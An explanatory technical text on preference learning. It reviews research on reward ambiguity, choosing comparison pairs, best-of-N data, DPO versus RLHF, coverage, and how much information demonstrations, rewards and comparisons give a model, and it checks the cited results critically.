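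Demonstrations reveal much less than comparisons, because a perfect demonstrator shows which actions are best but not by how much, or why. Suppose an attempt to cross an icy bridge succeeds half the time, staying put earns a reward of 0, and the demonstrator crosses. Reaching the far side might be worth 12 and falling in −10, which makes crossing worth 1 on average. But the demonstration fits equally well if the two values are swapped, because the average is the same. A robot that only has to cross the same bridge can use either reward. If somebody then repairs the bridge so that crossing always succeeds, the first reward still favours crossing but the second favours staying. One comparison between reaching the far side and falling in would have shown which reward was right.

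Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, a reward inferred from demonstrations can have any average value. If the environment stays the same and the aim is only to find the best policy, nearly all the ambiguities they study are harmless. The main exception is perfectly consistent comparisons in an environment with chance outcomes, as in the coin-flip example.

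Knox and colleagues found a harmful ambiguity in the reward that remains even with noisy comparisons. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best policy is to reach the exit quickly. If people compare short clips of equal length, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change. But the reward per step is now +1, and the best policy is to stay in the maze forever. The shift is harmless when every episode has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's total.

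This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues because the two papers assume different comparisons. If people also compare clips of different lengths, the constant affects which clip they prefer. With a reward of −1 per step, a 10-step clip beats a 20-step clip, and with +1 per step it loses. A trainer can therefore remove the ambiguity by mixing lengths, provided people judge clips by their total reward.

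Knox and colleagues doubt that people compare clips by their total reward. In one example, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total so far, but most people would surely prefer the second. They propose that people judge *regret*, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. With unlimited data, regret-based preferences always identify a reward with the same best policies as the true reward, with or without noise. In a simulated delivery task, regret also predicted human choices better than total reward did, and training on it gave better policies.

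The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people recognise good decisions. The two models coincide when there is no randomness and both clips start at the same point and run to the end of the task. This is roughly the case when a person compares two finished answers to one prompt. The difference between the models matters more when a person judges a single turn of a conversation, because the turn's value depends on what it leads to.

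### How many comparisons does it take?

Whether comparisons help a learner depends partly on who chooses them. In *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022), a learner sorting inputs into k classes gets either the correct class for each input or a comparison of every pair of classes, which amounts to a full ranking. The ranking includes the correct class and much more, but when inputs arrive at random, the learner may need as many of them with rankings as with correct classes. The proof concerns inputs along a line, with each class occupying one stretch. The informative inputs are those near a border between two stretches, where the correct class already helps to locate the border.

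The result changes when the learner can choose its questions. Finding the correct class for an input takes k − 1 comparisons, or 9 for ten classes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner that uses comparisons to imitate a label-based learner needs about k² of them in total, while one that knows the order of the classes along the line can ask only about neighbouring classes and needs about k. The label-based learner would need about k labels, so comparisons are the better choice if each is easier to give than a label. Yona and colleagues assume error-free answers and leave neural networks as an open question.

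Wang and colleagues compare preferences with rewards directly. They take any reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards, and put an interface between it and the people:

1. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that are still plausible given the comparisons so far.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of an attempt, the interface checks whether the plausible functions roughly agree on it. If they do, it returns that value and nobody has to judge anything.
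3. If they disagree, people compare the attempt with one fixed reference attempt many times. The interface converts the win rate into a reward (a 73% win rate means 1 more than the reference) and discards the functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with true rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be, not on how long training lasts. The usual pipeline has no such guarantee because it fits the reward model first, which requires informative attempts to compare before any policy exists that would produce them.

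The conditions are strict, however. The true reward must be among the candidates, and the trainer must know the exact curve that turns gaps into probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that even when only two curves are possible, the best policy can be impossible to determine. The curve also must not be too flat. Under the Bradley–Terry model, measuring a gap of 5 to a given precision takes about 30 times as many judgments as measuring a gap of 1, because people so rarely choose the lower-reward option. The interface must also provide independent judgments of the same pair. One person asked a hundred times would probably repeat the first answer, and a hundred different people may disagree for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap.

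In theory, learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards if the model of the people stating those preferences is correct, but in practice developers rarely know whether it is.

### Which pairs to compare

A common way to build a dataset is to generate a few answers per prompt and have people label one pair or all of them. But generating an answer costs much less than a human judgment. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore propose generating many answers and labelling only the most useful pairs. They study this for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and prove that the shortfall from the best possible policy is roughly proportional to

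(1/n) × tr(I Σ⁺)

where n is the number of comparisons. The matrix Σ describes how much the chosen pairs differ along each direction in which the parameters could move, and Σ⁺ is its (pseudo-)inverse, which is large where the pairs reveal little. The matrix I describes how much the policy changes along each direction. The trace, tr, adds up the products. A good set of pairs makes the total small by concentrating judgments on the differences that matter most to the policy. The exact formula requires the answer the trainer is looking for, but the starting model is a good enough substitute if training won't move it far.

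In simulations with known rewards, this rule left a shortfall 4–44% smaller than one earlier method and 58–61% smaller than another. Choosing the answers that the starting model produces most often did badly. On the Anthropic-HH dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, the researchers used the rule to select half or 60% of the pairs and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on them. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred its answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size. This was an easy test, because the model was small and the rival selection was arbitrary.

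Han and colleagues choose all the pairs before anyone labels them, which suits a project that sends work to annotators in batches. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a system that instead updates its estimate of each answer's quality as labels arrive and uses the estimates to pick the next pairs.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends comparing near-ties, since their outcome is the hardest to predict, while Pukdee and colleagues find that wide gaps make a reward easier to learn. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be right. A learner gets more information about the size of the gap from a near-tie than from a pair with an obvious winner, but it takes about 2,500 judgments to be reasonably sure which option is preferred when the true split is 52% to 48%. The first paper also takes the reward as given and studies which pairs to label, while the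 second considers ways of building the dataset that change the reward and widen its gaps.

Wide gaps aren't enough if the training pairs have little to do with the pairs that matter later. Pukdee and colleagues measure this by *connectivity*, which is high when any two reward functions that disagree on the test pairs also disagree on the training pairs. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions:

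| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP outperformed the first two datasets, which are largely about safety, even though its gaps were smaller. UltraFeedback had the widest gaps and performed best, but it also had the advantage of test data similar to its own. Four datasets are too few to establish how much each factor contributes.

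### Comparing the best of several answers

In a common recipe called best-of-N, the trainer generates N answers to a prompt, picks the best and pairs it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward this data teaches. The formula is simplest when the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the model. If each individual answer is rare, the learned gap between answers A and B is then approximately

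(N − 1) × log(F(A) / F(B))

where F is the fraction of the model's answers that are no better than the one in question. Take one answer at the 90th percentile and another at the 50th. With N = 2 the learned gap is 0.6, and with N = 16 it is 8.8. The order is right in both cases. But the gap reflects how many of the model's own answers fall between the two, and contains nothing about how much better people think the first one is. If the model produces few answers that are worse than acceptable but better than harmful, the learned gap between acceptable and harmful will be small, however much people care about it.

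Changing the mix of answers to suit the task may make reward models more accurate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they became more accurate when the mix included more low-scoring answers, and much less accurate when it included more high-scoring ones.

Raising N widens every gap but makes the comparisons less varied, because nearly all include an excellent answer and few are between two middling ones. In a synthetic test, a large N worked better with little data, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts from UltraFeedback, a large N also helped most when data was scarce, but with more data a small N only matched it. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated answers.

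Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a trainer short of human labels should use a large N. But finding the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, not the roughly four they count, which is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 judgments, compared with 8,192 for the larger dataset. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which is plausible for images but much less plausible for long answers.

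## Why not train directly on the comparisons as if they were labels?

A policy assigns a probability to every answer, just as a reward model assigns a score, so a trainer could skip the reward model and train the policy itself to pick the preferred answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a loss derived from the RLHF objective.

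### Deriving the DPO loss

For a prompt x, RLHF maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

where π₀ is the starting policy, usually the SFT model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the log term is the KL divergence, and β sets its price.

This objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward:

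π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The number Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π\*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective.

In the earlier example, the policy gave answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only C earned a reward of 1. The best policy gives C a probability of 0.23 when β = 1 and 0.86 when β = 0.25. A is twice as likely as B in both cases because they earn the same reward.

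A trainer can't apply this formula to a language model directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and the reward depends on how far the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability. As Han and colleagues note, the Z(x) term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

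−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward. Training is now supervised classification on a fixed set of pairs, with no sampling. Each update is the SFT update for the chosen answer minus the one for the rejected answer. This difference is multiplied by β and by the probability, under the policy's implied reward, that the rejected answer is preferred.

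The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both can become less likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three equally likely answers, where the model represents the second as halfway between the other two. Suppose people prefer the second to the first 73% of the time, and nobody has judged the third. With β = 1, DPO fits a gap of 1 between the first two, and the model's representation extends this trend to the third. The probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. That is right if the third answer is better, but the data include no comparison to confirm it.

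### Why a reward model should not help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument that leaving out the reward model should not make the results worse. Everything a reward model learns about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. The policy's own samples add no human judgments either. Fitting a reward model first can therefore lose information but not add any.

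They prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under three assumptions:

- The reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions, where a policy expresses a reward through its log-probabilities.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- There is no starting policy to stay close to, and the reinforcement learner instead gets a bonus for keeping its answers varied.

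The proof starts from the fact that both routes minimise the same loss over the same set of reward functions, so they find the same reward. A policy whose log-probabilities equal that reward is already the best policy for it, so reinforcement learning cannot improve the policy. A second theorem puts the starting policy back in and shows that RLHF and DPO still agree, provided the model can represent the policies that are best among all possible policies. Both theorems hold for any number of comparisons.

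Swamy and colleagues also analyse SPIN, which turns demonstrations into comparisons by treating each demonstration as the chosen answer and a sample from the policy as the rejected one. In a simplified version, the average update is exactly the SFT update, because the samples contribute nothing on average, for the same reason that a constant baseline contributes nothing to a policy gradient.

### The summarisation experiments

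In practice, training with a reward model usually works better than training directly on the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested whether this holds when the two methods differ as little as possible. They used the Reddit summarisation data and Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons.

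They then used DPO for the second stage too, to keep the optimiser the same. For each prompt, they sampled 25 summaries from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and made a new pair from the best and the worst. They sampled all the summaries before training, so the data came only from the starting policy.

Training on the policy's own summaries beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, with the same number of updates. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts, and the researchers repeated training with three random seeds. A further round also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgments. This round improved the training objective too, so the gain wasn't an artefact of how GPT-4o judges summaries.

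However, some of the gain may come from a wider gap in quality between the two summaries in each new pair. The offline pairs came from a mix of models, while the new pairs were the best and worst of 25 summaries from one model, and the choice of pairs affects what a model can learn from them.

### Explanations that fell short

The policy's own samples may make training easier even when they add no information, just as filling in extra squares of a sudoku makes it faster to solve although the original squares already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the on-policy training data, but the win rate barely improved.

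Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. Learning to judge routes through a maze takes only some examples of good and bad routes, but learning to walk through it requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset of summary pairs written by the SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the better summary in each pair. A round of on-policy training still improved the offline DPO policy.

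But on this dataset, where the offline pairs also came from the SFT model, the large gap in the main experiment disappeared, and on-policy training from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the reward model was relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. The result also suggests that the source of the answers explains part of the original gap.

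A third explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with the reward implied by a DPO policy, and with a version of that implied reward that ignored the starting policy. The ordinary model was best at predicting held-out human comparisons, and DPO's implied reward was worst. They ranked in the same order at picking the best of many new summaries. Better generalisation to unfamiliar answers can't explain why the ordinary model did better on the held-out comparisons, which were familiar data.

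### Is judging simpler to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging summaries well takes a simpler function than writing them well, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The reward model learns a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best under such simple rules, while DPO has to search all policies. A further theorem shows that DPO would give the same result as RLHF if a trainer could restrict it to those policies, but the only known way to restrict it is to fit the reward model first.

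Writing a summary is harder than judging one because it is written one token at a time. Suppose a summary earns 1 if it mentions that this is a first date and 0 otherwise. A judge only has to check for the mention, while a writer choosing the first word has to know how likely each opening is to lead to it. If the starting model goes on to mention the date in half of its summaries with one opening and a tenth of those with another, then with β = 1 the openings have values of 0.62 and 0.16 under the best policy. These values depend on the starting model as well as the reward, and DPO must learn them from comparisons of finished summaries.

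Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from comparing reward models of different sizes. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. So judging these summaries doesn't seem to require much capacity.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage of on-policy training should shrink when writing is as simple as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and the advantage fell to about one percentage point at most. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words match a human-written reference in order. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. On-policy training gave no improvement, even though the policy still had room to improve,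 since a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

Both results fit the explanation, but each could also be explained another way. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. And a reward model that never sees the reference will predict ROUGE-L poorly, so any method that relies on it should also perform poorly.

The gap also stayed at 10 to 12 points as the researchers trained on ever smaller fractions of the comparisons. Their explanation implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, but they suggest that for summarisation it would begin to close only with far more data than they had.

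### Different words for the same thing

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account of why DPO's implied reward ranks answers poorly. It argues that a policy can recognise correct answers without first learning to produce them. DPO's implied reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, so a correct answer can earn a high reward while remaining very improbable. With β = 0.1 and a required reward gap of 1, its probability needs to rise by a factor of at most about 22,000, so an answer that started at one in a trillion would still almost never appear.

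They demonstrated this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but thought to be hard to find in general. An ordinary reward model distinguished correct from incorrect routes 98.0% of the time. A one-billion-parameter model's implied reward did so 99.3% of the time, but that model never produced a correct route.

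Razin and colleagues instead blame the implied reward's dependence on exact words. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. DPO changes the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "terrified" at some point in a summary lowers that of "nervous", even though a judge would have liked either.

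To test this, researchers trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, ordinary reward models still scored 100%, while the implied rewards scored about 2%, nearly always ranking the wrong answer higher. On more realistic data, ordinary reward models were more robust to paraphrase and translation, but the implied rewards did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

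This rules out the claim that recognising an answer requires being able to write it. Swamy and colleagues instead claim that the simpler function takes less data to learn. The route puzzle is still some evidence against their claim, because checking a route is much easier than finding one, yet the implied reward did not fall behind. Reliance on exact words could also explain their summarisation results, because held-out summaries often express familiar points in new words.

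### When each route should win

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy are equally capable. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when they aren't, assuming unlimited comparisons:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Tie | DPO at least as good |
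| **Policy can't** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is too weak, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO may produce a worse one, and even collecting fresh comparisons of its own answers may not help. When only the reward model is too weak, RLHF loses information that DPO could have used. Shi and colleagues confirmed both patterns with a 774-million-parameter model by freezing half the policy's layers in one experiment and most of the reward model in another.

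They also show that DPO can need more data even when both models are capable enough. Suppose an answer has d features and people care about only k of them. After n comparisons, a reward model trained to use only a few features has an error of roughly k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. DPO can't take advantage of the small number of relevant features because its target combines the reward with the starting model's behavior, which involves all the features. If d is 4,096 and k is 10, k log(d) is about 83.

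This supports the idea that judging takes less data, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The proof uses two-token answers and an estimator that is hard to compute, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that an effective reward model uses 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At those proportions, the formula gives only about a two- to threefold advantage, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implied reward as data became scarce.

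### Answers missing from the data

Song and colleagues explain the gap by *coverage*, meaning how well the answers in the dataset represent those the trained policy might give. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often and never gives a third, and people like the first two equally. Because the third answer never appears in the data, DPO's loss is the same for a policy that gives the first two 50% each as for one that gives them 5% each and the third 90%, however bad the third answer is.

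They prove that DPO can fail in this way even when its implied reward is nearly correct for every answer the starting policy gives. To guarantee a good result, DPO needs data that covers every policy it could end up with. RLHF needs coverage only near the starting policy, because it computes the KL penalty on answers that the current policy produces. If the policy starts giving the third answer, the penalty rises immediately. An enormous reward for that answer could still outweigh the penalty, so the proof also assumes a limit on rewards, which developers often impose anyway.

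HyPO, a proposed remedy, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples, which need no labels or reward model scores. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. Some of the benefit of sampling must therefore come from keeping the policy close to the reference model.

Swamy, an author of both papers, accepts that coverage contributes to the gap but doubts that it explains all of the gap. Even with the penalty added, DPO performs worse than full on-policy methods, and some offline methods do well without any explicit tie to the starting policy. On-policy methods also do better on tasks where staying close to the starting policy isn't useful. Finally, the summarisation experiments used the same penalty for both routes. This last argument is weaker than the others because DPO's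 penalty acts only on the answers in its training pairs, so the same formula restrained the policy's own kind of answers in one run and other models' answers in the other.

Later evidence fits the coverage account well. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked a policy trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons as it moved away from its starting point. The policy's accuracy on held-out pairs of other models' answers kept rising, but the win rate of its own answers against the starting policy's peaked and then fell, a form of overoptimisation. Reinforcement learning with a reward model showed no such fall over the range tested. Close to the starting point, though, DPO had the higher win rate for the same KL divergence, so direct training on human comparisons has an advantage while the data still resembles what the policy writes.

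Avoiding the problem may not require continuous sampling. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier studies which found that DPO performed much better when researchers collected new pairs from the updated model every round. One of these studies found that this could beat sampling throughout training.

### Demonstrations, rewards and forgetting

Researchers have found a similar gap between SFT on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) used a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 5, 4, 10 and 7, for instance, the player can answer (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to the new rule, while those trained with SFT tended to memorise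 the old one.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning also forget less of what they could do before than models trained on demonstrations. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task. Many policies can solve a new task, and training on the model's own samples tends to find one close to the original model, while training on demonstrations can lead to a distant one.

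Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, dispute that reinforcement learning adds much ability of its own. They used the same card game and measured accuracy under the changed rule at three points:

| Model | Early in SFT | After full SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

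Accuracy under the original rule rose throughout SFT, then fell somewhat during reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restored an ability that prolonged SFT had damaged. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could no longer repair the damage.

The results are suggestive for Llama but very weak for Qwen. The percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands, which would mean Qwen lost and regained only six. The researchers also picked the early checkpoint because it scored highest under the changed rule, which biases the comparison in its favor. Even so, neither model did better after reinforcement learning than it had early in SFT. Anyone who starts a comparison from an overtrained SFT model can therefore credit reinforcement learning with performance that stopping SFT sooner would have preserved. The early model was, however, less accurate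 under the original rule.

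## How much does a model learn from each example?

Demonstrations, rewards and comparisons differ greatly in how much information they give a model. Information theory measures this in bits. The result of a fair coin flip gives one bit. More generally, finding out that an event with probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, so less likely events give more information.

### Counting the bits

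A demonstration gives the model a target at every token. A token provides one bit if the model had given it a probability of one half, and three bits if the probability was one eighth. The total over the demonstration is the SFT loss, measured in bits. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in 2025, language models usually have a loss of around one bit per token, so a worked solution of 200 tokens provides about 200 bits.

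A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit for the whole answer, however long the answer is. It gives a full bit only if the policy succeeds half the time. With a success rate of p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. When a policy nearly always fails, one more failure is hardly news.

A comparison also gives at most one bit. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons but gives at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, because there are only 24 possible orders. Some of the comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must rank above C. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons but gives at most 18.5 bits.

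Real judgments fall short of these limits. Suppose a learner has no idea which of two answers people prefer, and each judge picks the preferred one 73% of the time. One judgment then gives the learner only about 0.16 bits of information about which answer people prefer.

Stiennon and colleagues released 65,000 comparisons, which contain at most 65,000 bits, or about eight kilobytes. A reward model trained on them can score any number of summaries, but its scores add no new information about people's preferences.

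### How small can the update be?

If rewards provide so little information, a model should need little room to store what it learns from them. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and the dimension these thin matrices share is the adapter's *rank*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

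Thinking Machines used a policy gradient to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 10,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote 32 answers to each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with three million parameters did as well as full fine-tuning. In supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning after enough data, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner.

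These results fit the counting argument, but the reinforcement learning result is a weak test of the exact count. The adapter had almost ten times as many parameters as there were bits to store, so it would probably have had enough room even if each answer had provided several bits.

The limit of one bit follows from the form of the policy gradient, which multiplies ∇ log π(y | x) by the advantage. The policy writes the answer y before anyone scores it, so ∇ log π(y | x) contains no new information about the reward. All of that information comes from the advantage, which provides at most log₂ B bits if it can take B different values. Thinking Machines point out that other reinforcement learning algorithms might learn much more, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe after each action.

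Small adapters also work when the reward comes from human preferences. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a study in which an adapter matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning when researchers trained LLaMA-7B with RLHF.

### Information per unit of computing

When answers are long, a reward provides even less information per unit of computing. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text.

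Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. But for most of pretraining, the model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gains only about 3 bits per token. A model learning to reason may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, which gives it less than 0.0001 bits per token. On programming tasks that would take a person over an hour, Ord guesses that a model may write a million tokens. By these figures, pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token in the first case and 3 million times as much in the second, so the published range is only a rough guide.

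Ord stresses that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for rewards. Pretraining bits may also be less useful, since many of them concern details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Reinforcement learning had nevertheless greatly improved models' mathematics and programming by the time Ord wrote. His explanation is that the shortage of information limits how broadly a model improves but still lets it become very good at the tasks developers choose. This is a hypothesis that the counting argument doesn't establish.

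### Which bits matter?

A demonstration's bits can be divided into those that help the model get the answer right and those that don't. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the demonstration y\* is a correct solution. The probability of writing y\* is the probability of being correct multiplied by the probability of choosing y\* among the correct solutions. Taking logarithms gives

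−log₂ π(y\* | x) = −log₂ p − log₂ π(y\* | x, correct)

If the solution contains 200 bits and the policy succeeds 10% of the time, the first term is 3.3 bits. The other 197 or so specify which correct solution the demonstrator happened to write, including whether it uses "so" or "therefore" and which of two independent steps comes first. Twenty choices between two equally good options give over a million correct versions.

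Some of this surplus can still be useful. The demonstrator may have used a method that also solves harder problems, but the formula counts the choice of method as surplus if the policy could have solved this problem another way.

The same division explains why fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers doesn't provide hundreds of useful bits per answer. The model already writes text of this kind, so the only new information is that this particular answer was correct. The resulting update differs only in size from a policy gradient update with 0/1 rewards, as derived earlier.

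*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) argues that rewards help a model separate useful features from irrelevant ones. Over many sampled answers, features that make success more likely appear more often in the rewarded ones, so their effect accumulates. Arbitrary word choices appear about equally often in good and bad answers, so their effect cancels out. A single demonstration provides no such contrast, and SFT has to fit all of it, including the arbitrary word choices.

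### Thirteen parameters

To test this, Morris and colleagues developed TinyLoRA, which can change a whole network by adjusting a few numbers. It applies fixed random combinations of each weight matrix's strongest components, and the trained numbers set how much of each to add. All the layers can share the same numbers. With 13 numbers, the update takes 26 bytes.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that had already learned to follow instructions, was trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 13 trained parameters, it reached 91% accuracy after reinforcement learning and 83% after SFT. With 120, it reached 95% and 84%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

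However, the paper gives two starting accuracies for this model: 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table, which lists 76.0% for a smaller model with three billion parameters. If 76% is right, training 13 parameters raised accuracy by 15 points with reinforcement learning and 7 with SFT. If 88.2% is right, reinforcement learning raised it by only about 3 points and SFT lowered it by about 5.

An independent test supports the higher figure. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, measured about 91% accuracy for the same model before any training. Training 1 to 16 parameters with reinforcement learning then raised it by at most 0.4 percentage points. They trained on different mathematics problems, so this wasn't an exact replication, and differences in prompts may also affect the starting accuracy.

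The comparison with SFT is also weak because the demonstrations weren't the model's own answers, so the two methods differed in the source of the text as well as the type of feedback. A fairer test would include SFT on correct answers sampled from the model.

Tiny adapters also appear able to use detailed feedback. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that they earned about 10% more reward when a teacher model gave feedback on every token than when they learned directly from the final reward. This suggests that the relevance of the bits matters more for SFT than their number.

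Even so, very small updates can produce real gains. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no prior instruction training. On a standard set of 500 math problems, reinforcement learning improved its accuracy by 6.9 points when four parameters were trained, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with 81 million.

Another of their experiments shows how a small change can help so much. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen specialised in mathematics solved 41.5% of the GSM8K problems. Adjusting just two parameters, with the number of correct answers guiding the search, raised its accuracy by 27.3 percentage points on average. The model could already do much of the mathematics, but many of its answers had been getting stuck in endless repetition, and part of the gain came from stopping this.

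A small update also can't memorise much of its training data. Zhu and colleagues use this to limit how far accuracy can fall on new problems of the same kind. If the update takes C bits to write down and training used m problems, the main term in the limit is

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

For 13 numbers of 16 bits each and 7,500 problems, the bound is about 10 percentage points. For an adapter with three million such numbers, the bound is far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing, although the adapter may still work well on new problems.

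### When many answers are correct

Surplus bits can also harm learning. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with many correct answers where the user needs only one. SFT maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, so it trains the model to reproduce how often demonstrators write each answer. This works if the policies under consideration include one that matches those frequencies. Otherwise it can fail even if every demonstration is correct.

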